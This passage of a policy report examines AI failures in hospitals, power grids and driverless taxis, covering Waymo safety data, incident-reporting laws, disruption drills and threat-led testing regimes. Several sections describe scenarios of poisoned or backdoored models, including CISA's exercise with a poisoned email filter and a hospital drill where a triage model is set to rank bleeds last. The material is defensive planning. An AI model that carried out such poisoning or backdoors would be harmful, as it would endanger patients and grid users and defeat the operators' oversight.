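By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 in total. At the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, there would have been about 1,023.

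An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, gives similar results. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The 68% reduction is an average that varied widely by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few data, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

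Waymo's cars can have a good average safety record despite their failures in closed lanes because closures make up so little of their driving. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, or about 2,700 of Waymo's miles. If its cars were a thousand times as likely to have an injury crash on those miles as a human driver is on an average mile, they would have about ten more injury crashes. The total would rise from 182 to 192 and the reduction would slip from 82% to 81%, so almost nobody would see a problem even though road workers would be in great danger.

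Waymo's comparison is also limited as evidence about freeways because its human benchmark excludes freeway driving. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. The lack of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is weak reassurance as well. By the same calculation as the rule of three, 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a true risk of almost one in four per entry. The uncertainty is even greater because several cars running the same software entered closures on the same day, so the incidents were not independent.

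If Waymo's cars are barred from freeways, some passengers will travel by freeway with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on open freeways, more of those passengers may get hurt. But the cars had kept driving into freeway closures after Waymo tried to make them better at recognising closures. Until Waymo can show that a repair works, keeping the cars off freeways is a more reliable fallback than a narrower order that allows freeway driving except near known closures.

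### Why energy has so few public cases

Well-documented cases in which an AI model caused a power cut are hard to find. The closest parallel to the illustrative grid model is a forecasting error during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, forecast a peak of about 127,000 megawatts for 23 December, but demand reached about 135,000. Its forecasting tools learn from past days, and few of those had combined such a sudden freeze with the start of a holiday weekend. PJM got through the storm with reserves and emergency measures.

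Some utilities further south also underestimated demand, and several had to cut off customers. The cold had disabled many power stations, which did more to cause the cuts than the forecasts did, and human forecasters also struggled with the storm. For both reasons, it would be misleading to call this an AI failure.

Automated control can fail without any AI. In January 2019, a faulty measurement at a Florida power station made a turbine controller, which followed fixed rules, swing the plant's output up and down for about 18 minutes. The oscillation spread across the eastern half of the North American grid. An attacker who altered an AI model's inputs would likewise be trying to make the system act on false readings.

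Secrecy could account for some of the missing cases, since utilities have security reasons for not publishing details of their control rooms and American law exempts much of that information from disclosure. Limited use could also explain them, because if a control-room operator has to approve every schedule, some bad recommendations never take effect and nobody outside the company hears of them. The models may also work well. Poor records make it difficult to tell which explanation is right. One expert said that most utilities can't reconstruct what their AI did, and a company that can't do that can't attribute a failure to the AI.

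The list of AI incidents at utilities is short, probably mainly because utilities have made limited use of AI so far. If so, it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen as they give AI more control. Forecasting is easier to monitor from outside. The US Energy Information Administration publishes day-ahead demand forecasts alongside actual demand for most of the country, so anyone can look for large errors. But the data do not include which software produced each forecast or whether a person changed it.

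### How incident records come to exist

Most public records exist because a law requires someone to report an event. Each law defines the event differently, and most were written for crashes, injuries or break-ins, so a model's errors can easily fall outside all of them if they cause no obvious accident.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Example of a failure it could miss |
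|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption | A two-hour power cut that hurts nobody |
| NIS2 | Operator | Incident causing severe disruption or considerable damage, or able to | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | Poisoning that nobody has detected |
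| FDA device reports | Device maker; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Harm to which a device may have contributed; for makers, dangerous malfunctions too | Usually 30 days for makers, 10 working days for hospitals | A late scan that staff blame on a busy night |
| NHTSA crash order | Maker or operator of an automated vehicle | Crashes above a set level of harm or damage | 5 days for the worst, monthly for others | Entering a closed lane without a crash |
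| NERC standard CIP-008 | Operators of covered grid systems | Cyber attacks on those systems, including some attempts | 1 hour, or the next day for attempts | Altered data in an archive outside the protected network |
| US Energy Department form DOE-417 | Electricity companies | Large outages, emergency power cuts and some attacks | 1 or 6 hours for urgent events | A bad forecast behind a weather-related outage |
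| CIRCIA | Covered operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | Drift and plain error |

Article 73 of the AI Act would do little for the three illustrative systems, although it looks broad. The grid model is probably not high-risk, and driverless taxis fall under vehicle law. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. For infrastructure systems, the reporting duty will not start until the postponed high-risk rules apply. It also covers only "irreversible" disruption, which excludes most power cuts because operators can reverse them.

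FDA reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. If a model that prioritizes scans ranks a brain bleed as routine and the radiologist finds it two hours later, the patient's notes may record a delay but no malfunction. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that injured nobody, although those reports would give the earliest warning.

The American crash rules produce much better data, but IIHS found that regulators still can't use them to monitor a rapidly growing industry. Companies must report crashes but not the miles their vehicles drive, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, while other companies do not. Researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge from written descriptions which crashes a human driver would have reported.

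The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would give the United States a single reporting duty across hospitals, energy and transport. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Operators do not have to report under the Act until a final rule takes effect. Even then, the rule will cover only cyber incidents, so operators would not have to report the sepsis model's missed cases or Waymo's closed-lane entries under it.

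A poisoned model that still seems to work could go unreported under all of these laws. Suppose the electricity company fails to catch the poisoned grid-model update from the earlier example and has to cut off a district on a freezing evening. It reports the outage to the Energy Department and blames the weather. Its security staff have seen no intrusion, so they file no cyber report. An investigator could find the real cause later, but only if the company had kept that version of the model and that evening's inputs. The AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but this would probably not apply to the grid model.

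## How disruption drills are run

Drills let staff practise for failures that are too rare or too badly recorded to learn from in ordinary service. Hospitals, electricity companies and transport operators already hold many drills, often because the law requires them, but few seem to have rehearsed the failure of an AI system. The clearest examples are two tabletop exercises that CISA ran in 2024, but both concentrated on how companies and government agencies share information, and neither set out to test whether a service could keep running without its AI.

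### Forms of drill

Drills differ mainly in how much the players actually do. The table uses the illustrative scan model.

| Form | What happens | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through a scenario with a facilitator | Managers decide who would call in another radiologist | Whether the radiologist answers the phone |
| Functional exercise | Staff do their real jobs in response to simulated events | Radiologists sort a copy of the reading list by hand | The strain of real patients and a long outage |
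| Live exercise on a training network | A red team attacks working computers that are cut off from the service | Security staff fight an intruder in a copy of the image archive | Whether doctors and nurses can cope meanwhile |

A tabletop exercise is cheap and suits questions of authority, such as who may switch off the scan model at three in the morning, but players tend to describe the plan instead of carrying it out. Minnkota, an electricity cooperative serving parts of North Dakota and Minnesota, noticed this in its earlier drills, when players said they would call the county's emergency managers but nobody did. In 2025 the cooperative invited the county's staff to take part.

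### The parts of a drill

Minnkota's drill was its local version of GridEx, the North American electricity industry's largest security exercise. Planners began work in January on the two-day exercise, held in November with more than 100 players, according to *Controlled chaos*, an article on the cooperative's own news site (Fladhammer, 2025).

Planners start by setting objectives. One of Minnkota's was to build better relationships with outside agencies. Objectives are more useful when an observer can check whether they were met. For example, "sort the reading list by hand within 30 minutes of losing the model" is easier to assess than "improve readiness for AI failure."

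The *scenario* is the story that connects the events. GridEx's organisers supplied one about a hostile state called Crimsonia, along with a master list of *injects*, the scripted news and data that force players to make decisions. Minnkota's planners chose injects from the list and adapted them to their own power lines and equipment. *Controllers* release the injects and keep the drill moving. Minnkota recruited subject experts as controllers, and they also helped write the technical details.

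*Evaluators* watch the drill without taking part and record what people did and when. The *after-action report* compares those records with the drill's objectives. Minnkota also asked players for their observations, which filled more than 80 handwritten cards, and followed up with a survey. Its planners intended to turn the comments into tasks. Each *tracked repair* needs an owner, a deadline and someone who later checks that it works, or the same fault may reappear in the next drill.

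A drill about AI needs to show participants what the failing system would show them. If the simulated fault is that a model ranks scans wrongly, the radiologist should see a believable reading list with a few bleeds near the bottom. Handing the radiologist a card that describes the fault would remove the hardest part of the task, which is noticing it. Somebody has to prepare the list in advance, and a small hospital may need help from the model's provider.

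Staffing is a common obstacle. In ArmorText's podcast *How Grid Exercises Shape Real-World Resilience*, the manager of GridEx says that some utilities have more than 20 planners for the exercise and others have one. For small utilities, the organisers now offer a ready-made version with two short scenarios, one on physical and one on cyber security, and a slide deck for a simple tabletop exercise. In *GridEx VIII*, Graham (2025) recommends both to utilities without the staff to write their own. An AI scenario in the same format would probably reach more utilities than a new exercise would.

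### CISA's AI exercises and playbook

CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The participants CISA named were technology companies, such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Palo Alto Networks, and federal bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The list included no hospitals, electricity companies or transport operators.

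The scenario is on the public web page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It has three modules, with events that include the poisoning of an AI email filter and the download of a malicious model. New government players join late without knowing what has happened.

The poisoned-filter scenario tests whether staff can recognise an attack that looks like poor performance. A filter that lets through more bad emails than usual may have drifted, or the emails may be better written. Players have to decide when to suspect tampering and whether to call the filter's supplier, their own security team or the source of its training data. Replacing the filter would not end the incident, because the attacker may already have obtained passwords through emails it let through.

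The malicious-download scenario tests record-keeping. A model file can carry ordinary malicious code as well as a backdoor, so the company must quickly find every machine that loaded it. Without good provenance records, it might have to search every server. The company also has to consider other customers, who may still be downloading the same file.

Government agencies join the drill late to test the handover, because in a real incident they usually arrive after the affected company has started to respond. They need to learn what is known, what is only suspected and what the company has already changed. For example, if the company has wiped an infected machine to get back to work, investigators may have lost the evidence of how the attacker got in. Companies must also decide what they can share without breaking promises to customers.

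AI was therefore both the system that failed in this exercise and the attacker's way in. But losing an email filter is a mild disruption for an essential service, because staff can read their email more carefully while the filter is off. Participants would not have to dispatch power stations without a forecast or find the one urgent scan among thirty.

The second exercise, in September 2024, was more closely tied to working services because it included critical-infrastructure organisations that were adding AI to their operations. They helped test a draft of CISA's response playbook. CISA has posted only the first scenario, so outsiders can't judge how hard the second one was or whether any operator had to use a fallback mode.

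CISA published the finished playbook, the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. It is voluntary and deals mainly with sharing information. It lists what a company should tell CISA about an AI incident, such as how staff noticed it and which systems it affected, and explains what CISA will do with the report. Following it would not give a utility a plan for running the control room by hand.

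CISA planned to keep revising the playbook but seems not to have published a revision. In September 2025, eight months after publication, CISA's page on the exercises still described the playbook as forthcoming. The playbook's legal basis includes a 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information. That law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it.

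### The largest exercises

#### GridEx

GridEx takes place every two years. GridEx VIII ran on 18 and 19 November 2025, and executives and officials held a tabletop exercise the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned American utilities. Graham notes that participation by small and medium utilities grew by 70%.

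Players at Minnkota faced malware, failing communications, misinformation and attackers who cut down power structures with chainsaws. In the executives' tabletop exercise, drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station, and operators had to cut off large numbers of customers (summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*). NERC released its lessons-learned report on 2 March 2026, according to APPA (2026).

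The finding that attracted the most attention was about drone law. A NERC official told Utility Dive that federal rules treat a drone much like any other aircraft, so a utility may watch one approach but can generally deal with it only after it has landed. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to clarify which detection equipment utilities may use. It also recommended better communication between the industry's crisis council and the coordinators who oversee regional grids. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reprinted a third recommendation, that military bases and utilities work out together how much power the bases need.

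GridEx VIII appears not to have included AI. An attacker could have used AI to write the misinformation, but that wouldn't have changed the players' task. The 2023 executive tabletop was closer to an AI failure. Its 75 organisations dealt with compromised grid-control software, according to ASIS International's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024). Operators can't trust their screens when that software is compromised, and they face the same problem with a poisoned forecast. The organisers could fairly easily adapt a scenario like that into an AI drill for GridEx IX in 2027.

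#### Locked Shields

The CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, runs a live exercise called Locked Shields. The 2026 exercise involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations (CCDCOE, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). Sixteen multinational teams defended energy infrastructure and other systems, and the exercise ended on 24 April (Nordic Defence Sector, *Swedish-French team on the podium at Locked Shields*, 2026). The attacks took place on 22 and 23 April, after more than a week of training (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026).

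The defending teams compete for points while a red team attacks their systems in real time. The organisers get a record of what each team did, which is better evidence than a survey of how prepared the players felt. But the teams are mostly cyber specialists, so a good score is weak evidence that a control room or hospital ward could work without its usual software.

AI's role in the 2026 scenario is unclear. The organisers added "AI-driven narratives" in 2025, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). If that phrase means AI-generated propaganda, AI was the attacker's tool that year. Nothing public suggests that teams in either year had to deal with a poisoned or drifting model.

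#### Cyber Shield and Cyber Storm

Even less is public about the two American exercises. Cyber Shield is the National Guard's annual training event for its cyber units. Public information about the 2026 event seems too limited to show whether AI was used as a tool, treated as a target or not involved.

Cyber Storm is CISA's national exercise for government and industry, held every two years. The 2022 exercise had more than 2,000 players, and its aims included working out who does what in a cyber incident with physical effects, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII*. On that schedule, Cyber Storm X was due in 2026, but there seems to be no public account of whether it took place, and no final report. That is a loss, because other organisations can learn from an exercise only if its organisers publish what went wrong.

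### Hospital and transport drills

Hospitals have long rehearsed "downtime", when electronic records are unavailable and staff work on paper. Public accounts of drills for losing an AI system are much harder to find. The closest examples involve other digital systems.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, focused its 2022 Cyber Europe exercise on healthcare. The scenario began with manipulated laboratory results and an attack on hospital networks. False results are harder to handle than missing ones because a doctor may act on them. At the 2017 CyberMed Summit, a medical security conference in Arizona, doctors treated simulated patients whose medical devices had supposedly been hacked. Staff would face the same difficulty with a misranked scan, since they would first look for a medical explanation.

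ENISA's 2018 exercise was about aviation and started with check-in machines failing at an airport. A real event provided a harder scenario in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took much longer to recover than most airlines, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with all the changes. A transport drill that ends when the computers restart would miss this scheduling backlog.

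On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that some stood waiting in the road, and Waymo suspended its service. In a tabletop exercise, participants could have asked beforehand how many cars the remote staff could help at the same time. A functional exercise could have measured that number by sending the staff a thousand simulated requests.

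### Existing duties to hold drills

American law already requires drills in all three sectors. None of the rules in the table mentions AI, so whether an AI scenario would count depends on what each required drill is meant to test.

| Duty | Who must comply | What they must do | Would an AI scenario count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare and Medicaid emergency-preparedness rule | Hospitals in either programme | Two exercises a year, one of them full-scale or, failing that, functional | Yes, if it tests the hospital's emergency plan |
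| NERC CIP-008 | Operators of high- and medium-impact grid systems | Test the incident response plan every 15 months | Only for a cyber attack on a covered system |
| NERC CIP-003 | Operators of low-impact grid systems | Test the incident response plan every 36 months | Only for a cyber attack on a covered system |
| NERC CIP-009 | Operators of high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres | Test recovery plans every 15 months; for high-impact systems, a working exercise every 36 | Only if the recovery plan covers the model |
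| NERC EOP-008 | Organisations that run grid control rooms | Switch to backup facilities once a year and work from them for two hours | Not by itself, but it could be an added condition |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) rail directives | Designated railways | Exercise the cyber incident plan once a year | Only for a cyber incident |
| Federal passenger-train emergency rules | Passenger railways | Full-scale emergency simulation every year, or every two for small commuter lines | Only if the failure leads to an emergency on a train |

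Hospitals have the most freedom. The rule requires them to plan for "all hazards" based on their own risk assessment. The second exercise of the year may be a tabletop, such as a discussion about losing the scan model. The full-scale exercise normally involves the wider community, so it would need a larger scenario, such as a cloud failure that disables AI in every hospital in a city. A hospital that has activated its plan in a real emergency may skip its next full-scale exercise, so a hurricane could postpone an AI drill.

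The NERC standards on cyber incidents are narrower. Graham points out that participating in GridEx can help a utility meet the testing requirements in CIP-008 and CIP-003. A scenario in which an intruder poisons a model on a covered system should also count, but a drift scenario would not, because it involves no attack. The illustrative grid model may fall outside the standards because of their 15-minute limit.

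Recovery tests under CIP-009 could falsely reassure operators. The usual way to recover a damaged system is to restore the latest backup, but if an attacker poisoned the grid model in October, the November backup contains the poisoned version. A useful drill would require staff to identify the last clean version.

The EOP-008 test is the best existing model for a fallback drill. The operator has to switch to its backup facilities, record how long the switch took, and then work from the backup for at least two continuous hours. A regulator could apply the same design to AI by requiring a control room to work without its forecasting model for two hours and report how long the switch took.

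Electricity companies also rehearse restarting the grid after a blackout. PJM, the grid operator that underestimated demand during Winter Storm Elliott, scheduled its autumn 2026 drills for 5 October to 7 November and asked for them to be held at local sites. PJM's *2026 Spring Restoration Drill Presentation* (2026) also considers using winter conditions in one of each year's two drills, without changing the timetable, after a joint study recommended more simulator training for extreme cold. PJM could add the loss of AI forecasts in the same way, since operators would miss them most in extreme cold.

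### A drill at the hospital

The example below is a functional exercise at the illustrative hospital, and all its figures are invented. As in the red-team test, staff work on a copy of the reading list while colleagues look after real patients. Anyone can stop the drill if a real emergency needs more people.

#### The model stops

The drill begins with an empty list and a message that the triage model provider's cloud is down. Twelve scans arrive every hour. The radiologists can read 15 an hour with the model but only 9 without it, because without it they must keep stopping to sort the list and answer calls about urgent cases.

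During the six-hour outage, the list of unread scans grows by three an hour, so 18 are waiting when the model returns. The radiologists can then read 15 an hour while 12 more arrive, so the list shrinks by three an hour and takes another six hours to clear, which brings the total disruption to 12 hours.

Now suppose the manager calls in another radiologist, who starts two hours into the outage, reads three scans an hour and goes home when the model is back online.

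| Hours since the model stopped | Scans waiting without extra help | Scans waiting with an extra radiologist from hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 (model returns) | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Scans wait a combined 108 hours without the extra radiologist and 36 hours with one. The phone call removes two-thirds of the delay, but only if the manager makes it early. The drill should therefore test whether the manager has the authority to call someone in and a current list of phone numbers.

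The total does not show the longest wait for a single patient. If staff read scans in order of arrival and nobody comes to help, that wait is 90 minutes, for a scan that arrives four and a half hours into the outage. Sorting by hand should protect patients who obviously need an urgent scan, such as someone who arrives unconscious, but it is less likely to protect a patient with a slow bleed and a mild headache.

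With little spare capacity, recovery can take much longer than the outage. If 14 scans arrived every hour instead of 12, a six-hour outage would leave 30 waiting. The department could then reduce the backlog by only one scan an hour, so it would need 30 hours to catch up. A hospital that has used AI to handle more patients with the same staff may be in this position without realising it.

#### The model keeps running but is wrong

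In the harder version of the drill, no outage message appears. At 20:00, 15 routine scans are waiting and the model seems to be working, but the controllers have set it to rank every brain bleed last. A scan with a bleed arrives at 20:10.

The radiologists are still reading 15 scans an hour, but each new scan goes ahead of this one, so the number in front falls by only three an hour. They reach the bleed after five hours, at 01:10, instead of the one hour it would have taken if no new scans had gone ahead of it. Reading the scans in order of arrival would have been much safer than trusting the model. A manager who watches only the number of scans waiting would see the list getting shorter and think that all was well.

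The controllers give the players three chances to notice:

1. At 20:50 a doctor on the ward phones to ask why there is no result for a patient who is becoming confused.
2. At 21:30 a radiologist reading a scan from the bottom of the list finds another bleed.
3. At 22:00 the provider sends a routine email about an update it installed that afternoon.

The phone call tests whether staff ask why the model ranked the missing scan last, or just find and read it, apologise and carry on. The second bleed makes coincidence a less likely explanation. The email gives a possible cause and tests whether such notices reach anyone on duty in the evening.

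Suppose a radiologist becomes suspicious after the first call and tells the supervisor at 21:00. The supervisor switches to manual sorting at 21:15, and staff find and read the scan at 21:20. They also have to check all the other scans the model has ranked, because switching the model off doesn't correct the order of the existing list.

Three measures summarise the response.

- *Time to detect* runs from the first harmful output until someone reports that the model may be wrong. Here it is 50 minutes.
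- *Time to fallback* runs from that report until the service is working without the model. Here it is 15 minutes.
- *Harm avoided* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had acted. The patient waited 70 minutes instead of five hours, so the response saved 3 hours and 50 minutes.

Evaluators can time the first two with a clock. To estimate the third, they have to replay the same arrivals without the staff's actions, and the result depends on their assumptions. If the hospital had adopted the 40-minute limit on emergency scans that its red-team test recommended, staff would have read the scan by 20:50 whether or not they suspected the model, so the response would have saved this patient no time.

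The hospital should also run some sessions in which the model is right and the worried doctor is mistaken. Otherwise staff may learn to switch the model off after every complaint, which cuts their capacity from 15 scans an hour to 9. Fast detection is a good result only if false alarms are also rare.

Players who know they are in an AI drill will look for an AI fault, so 50 minutes is probably optimistic. The hospital could get a fairer figure by telling staff that a test will happen within the next two months, then putting the altered list into an ordinary training session. It could also send the real model a known scan of a bleed every hour and keep that scan off the radiologists' list. An automatic alarm could then detect this fault within an hour, even if nobody suspected it.

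### Whether drills improve later responses

Drills clearly expose problems. Utilities learned from GridEx that they did not understand the law on drones, and a hospital can easily discover that its phone list is two years old. It is much harder to show that participants respond better to a real emergency months later.

Much of the evidence comes from the participants. Fladhammer reports that Minnkota's players found the pace realistic and the training meaningful, but the cooperative organised the event itself and collected these opinions from its own staff and members. The praise in CISA's announcement of its first AI exercise comes from participating companies, several of which sell AI security. Their comments may be sincere, but they were made before anyone had used the lessons in an incident.

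Medical research has the same weakness. In 2004, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff and concluded that drills could be effective, but that the evidence was limited and more rigorous studies were needed. In a 2020 study by Skryabina and colleagues, British health staff who had responded to a terrorist attack said they felt better prepared if they had previously taken part in an exercise. Their answers are more useful than a survey taken on the day of a drill because they had since responded to a real attack. But feeling prepared doesn't show that they treated patients faster, and staff who volunteer for exercises may be more capable to begin with.

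The best evidence on drills comes from emergencies common enough for their outcomes to be counted. Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied births at a Bristol hospital in which the baby's shoulder became stuck. After staff began practicing regularly on a mannequin, the share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The researchers measured injuries rather than staff opinions, but they compared one hospital before and after the training, so other improvements over the same years could explain part of the change.

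A later randomised trial, THISTLE, introduced similar training in 12 Scottish maternity units and found no overall effect on the condition of newborn babies. The Bristol hospital had developed its own course, which taught one physical technique for one emergency. The Scottish units had to adopt a course developed elsewhere, and it covered a wider range of emergencies. Either difference could explain the result, and so could the choice of outcome, since most babies in poor condition at birth have not had a shoulder stuck.

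An outage drill resembles the Bristol training more than a general discussion of AI risk does, because staff practise a specific task they will have to do in a real outage, such as sorting scans by hand. Noticing that a model is making errors without any alert is a less specific skill, and success in one scenario may not carry over to another. Staff who have learned to check the bottom of the list for bleeds might not notice when a model starts missing spinal fractures.

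Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the drill speeds up fault detection. If 20 hospitals agreed to hold it, they could draw lots for which ten went first. Six months later, before the other ten held their drill, evaluators could give all 20 the same unannounced test with a different fault and compare how long the two groups took to detect it.

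## Earlier testing mandates and proposals for AI

Large banks in Europe and nuclear power stations in the United States already have to undergo mock attacks. The banks' published results show that these tests keep finding serious weaknesses, but they don't show how much harm the tests have prevented. The main American proposals for AI in essential services are milder, and most would create voluntary programmes or new plans. The only proposal that clearly involves attacking models is aimed at developers of the most advanced models.

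### Threat-led tests of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since 17 January 2025 (European Central Bank, 2025). It requires selected companies to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, in which a red team imitates the criminals or foreign states most likely to attack that company. The team attacks live systems, and almost nobody at the company knows about the test.

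*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. A public authority can exempt a company whose failure would do little damage, and can add one that others depend on heavily or could not easily replace. For the euro area's significant banks, that authority is the ECB, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a law-firm blog.

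Companies must hold a test at least every three years, although the authority can change the interval (the wording is in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), a copy of the Act's Article 26). For a bank, a test runs as follows:

1. *Preparation.* The authority notifies the bank, which has six months to propose which critical functions the testers may attack. A small control team inside the bank manages the test under a code name.
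2. *Intelligence.* An outside firm spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. The bank then chooses at least three attack scenarios, of which only one may rest on an imagined future threat.
3. *Attack.* The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a password or other help, much as the water utility did in CISA's "assume breach" test.
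4. *Review.* The bank tells its security staff about the test. Within ten weeks, they and the testers replay the attack together.
5. *Repair.* Once the authority has accepted both sides' reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the remedy and the people responsible.

The authority then issues an attestation confirming that the bank carried out the test properly, not that the bank is secure.

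The lead tester needs five years' experience, and at least two colleagues need two years each. A company may use its own staff for some tests but must hire external testers for at least every third one. Banks that the ECB classifies as significant must always use external testers. The intelligence firm must be external even when the testers are the company's own staff.

The Commission took the method from TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks had already used in voluntary tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives no pass or fail because the tests are meant to help the company learn. It treats three years as the normal interval between tests because of the cost. It also allows countries to include other sectors, such as utilities, so a government could apply the method to electricity companies.

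The method would need changes for AI. Testers may attack a model that supports a critical function, but they are not required to. The process can also take more than a year from the authority's notice to the repair plan, and by then a provider that retrains its model every month would have replaced it a dozen times.

### What the British results show

Britain has run similar tests, called CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) counted 469 successful attack tactics across 13 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. Many weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, administrators had more access than they needed, and some help desks did little to check who was calling.

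The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) had reported much the same problems in the programme's tenth year. The 2025 edition attributes their persistence partly to quick repairs, which often leave the underlying cause in place. For example, a bank may delete an exposed password that testers found without changing the working habits that exposed it.

These results do not prove that the tests fail. The programme covers different firms in different years, and a skilled team with months to work will nearly always find something. The published reviews do not give the number of tactics that failed or compare a firm's first test with its second, so an outsider cannot tell whether the firms are improving.

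The firms' self-assessments were more favourable than the results of the attacks. In 2025 the firms scored themselves above target in every area of threat intelligence, and most rated their daily intelligence operations as their strongest area. A year earlier, operations had been among the lowest-scoring areas. The firms may have improved, or a different group of firms may have scored itself more generously. In either case, a regulator would learn more from the attacks than from the scores.

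American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the British tests with the much lighter assessments of American banks. Comparing the two countries could in principle show how much harm the tests prevent, but their banks differ in too many other ways. A lottery like the one suggested for hospital drills would give regulators better evidence, although serious breaches are so rare that regulators would probably have to compare detection times rather than breaches.

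### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold *force-on-force* exercises at nuclear power stations at least every three years. A mock assault team tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the guards try to stop it. The commission runs the exercise itself and must ensure that the operator corrects serious defects. It reports the results to Congress every year in classified and public versions.

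The guards know roughly when the exercise will happen, because a surprise assault on armed people would be dangerous. The exercises are therefore a weaker test of ordinary alertness than a covert bank test. They also cannot show how many attacks they have prevented, because no American plant has faced a real assault of the kind they simulate.

### What the proposals for AI would do

Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators should build in resilience to AI problems soon, before changes become too expensive. Utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security consequences ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI if operators wait. They also argue that investment in AI is now strong enough to pay for these measures. The case for acting soon is especially persuasive for contracts, because a utility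 that signs a ten-year agreement without a right to test the model may not get one until the agreement ends.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, focuses on whether operators can manage AI at all. Participants found that operators differed widely in money, staff and data. They also found that responsibility for AI risk was often unclear, and one called it a "hot potato" that executives throw to each other. The report recommends more help for poorer operators, one clearly responsible person in each company and clearer rules on which AI incidents to report. A testing mandate would depend on all three, since somebody has to receive the red team's findings and have the authority to act on them.

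Banerjee and Aarne propose testing AI developers with actual attacks. Teams from American intelligence agencies would target the developers' computer systems, and private specialists would try to poison their models. They also propose voluntary security frameworks, a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and new research programmes. They argue that market incentives alone are unlikely to get this work funded.

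Their proposal deliberately spares smaller models, so nobody would attack the load-forecasting model in a utility's control room.

A bill in Congress would cover more sectors but seems to require less testing. Senator Mark Warner introduced the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act on 12 June 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News* (2026), the bill would give CISA nine months to update its cybersecurity plans for all 16 critical-infrastructure sectors and require an update every two years after that. It would also require assessments of AI-assisted attacks and of weaknesses in the supply chain for AI models, but as introduced it sets no penalty.

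Tech Jacks Solutions describes duties that fall mainly on CISA, although it expects the bill to extend duties like those of federal agencies to private operators. A plan that CISA updates does not by itself oblige a hospital to test anything. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The next Congress already faces calls for safeguards. In *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*, Keith (2026) reports that a panel urged AI developers and infrastructure companies to cooperate more.

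The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to protect AI systems from attack by designating the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure (ARI, 2026). CISA would lead its protection, although the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy and might resist, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The designation would help protect the data centre that runs a hospital's scan model, but it would not show whether the model misses bleeds.

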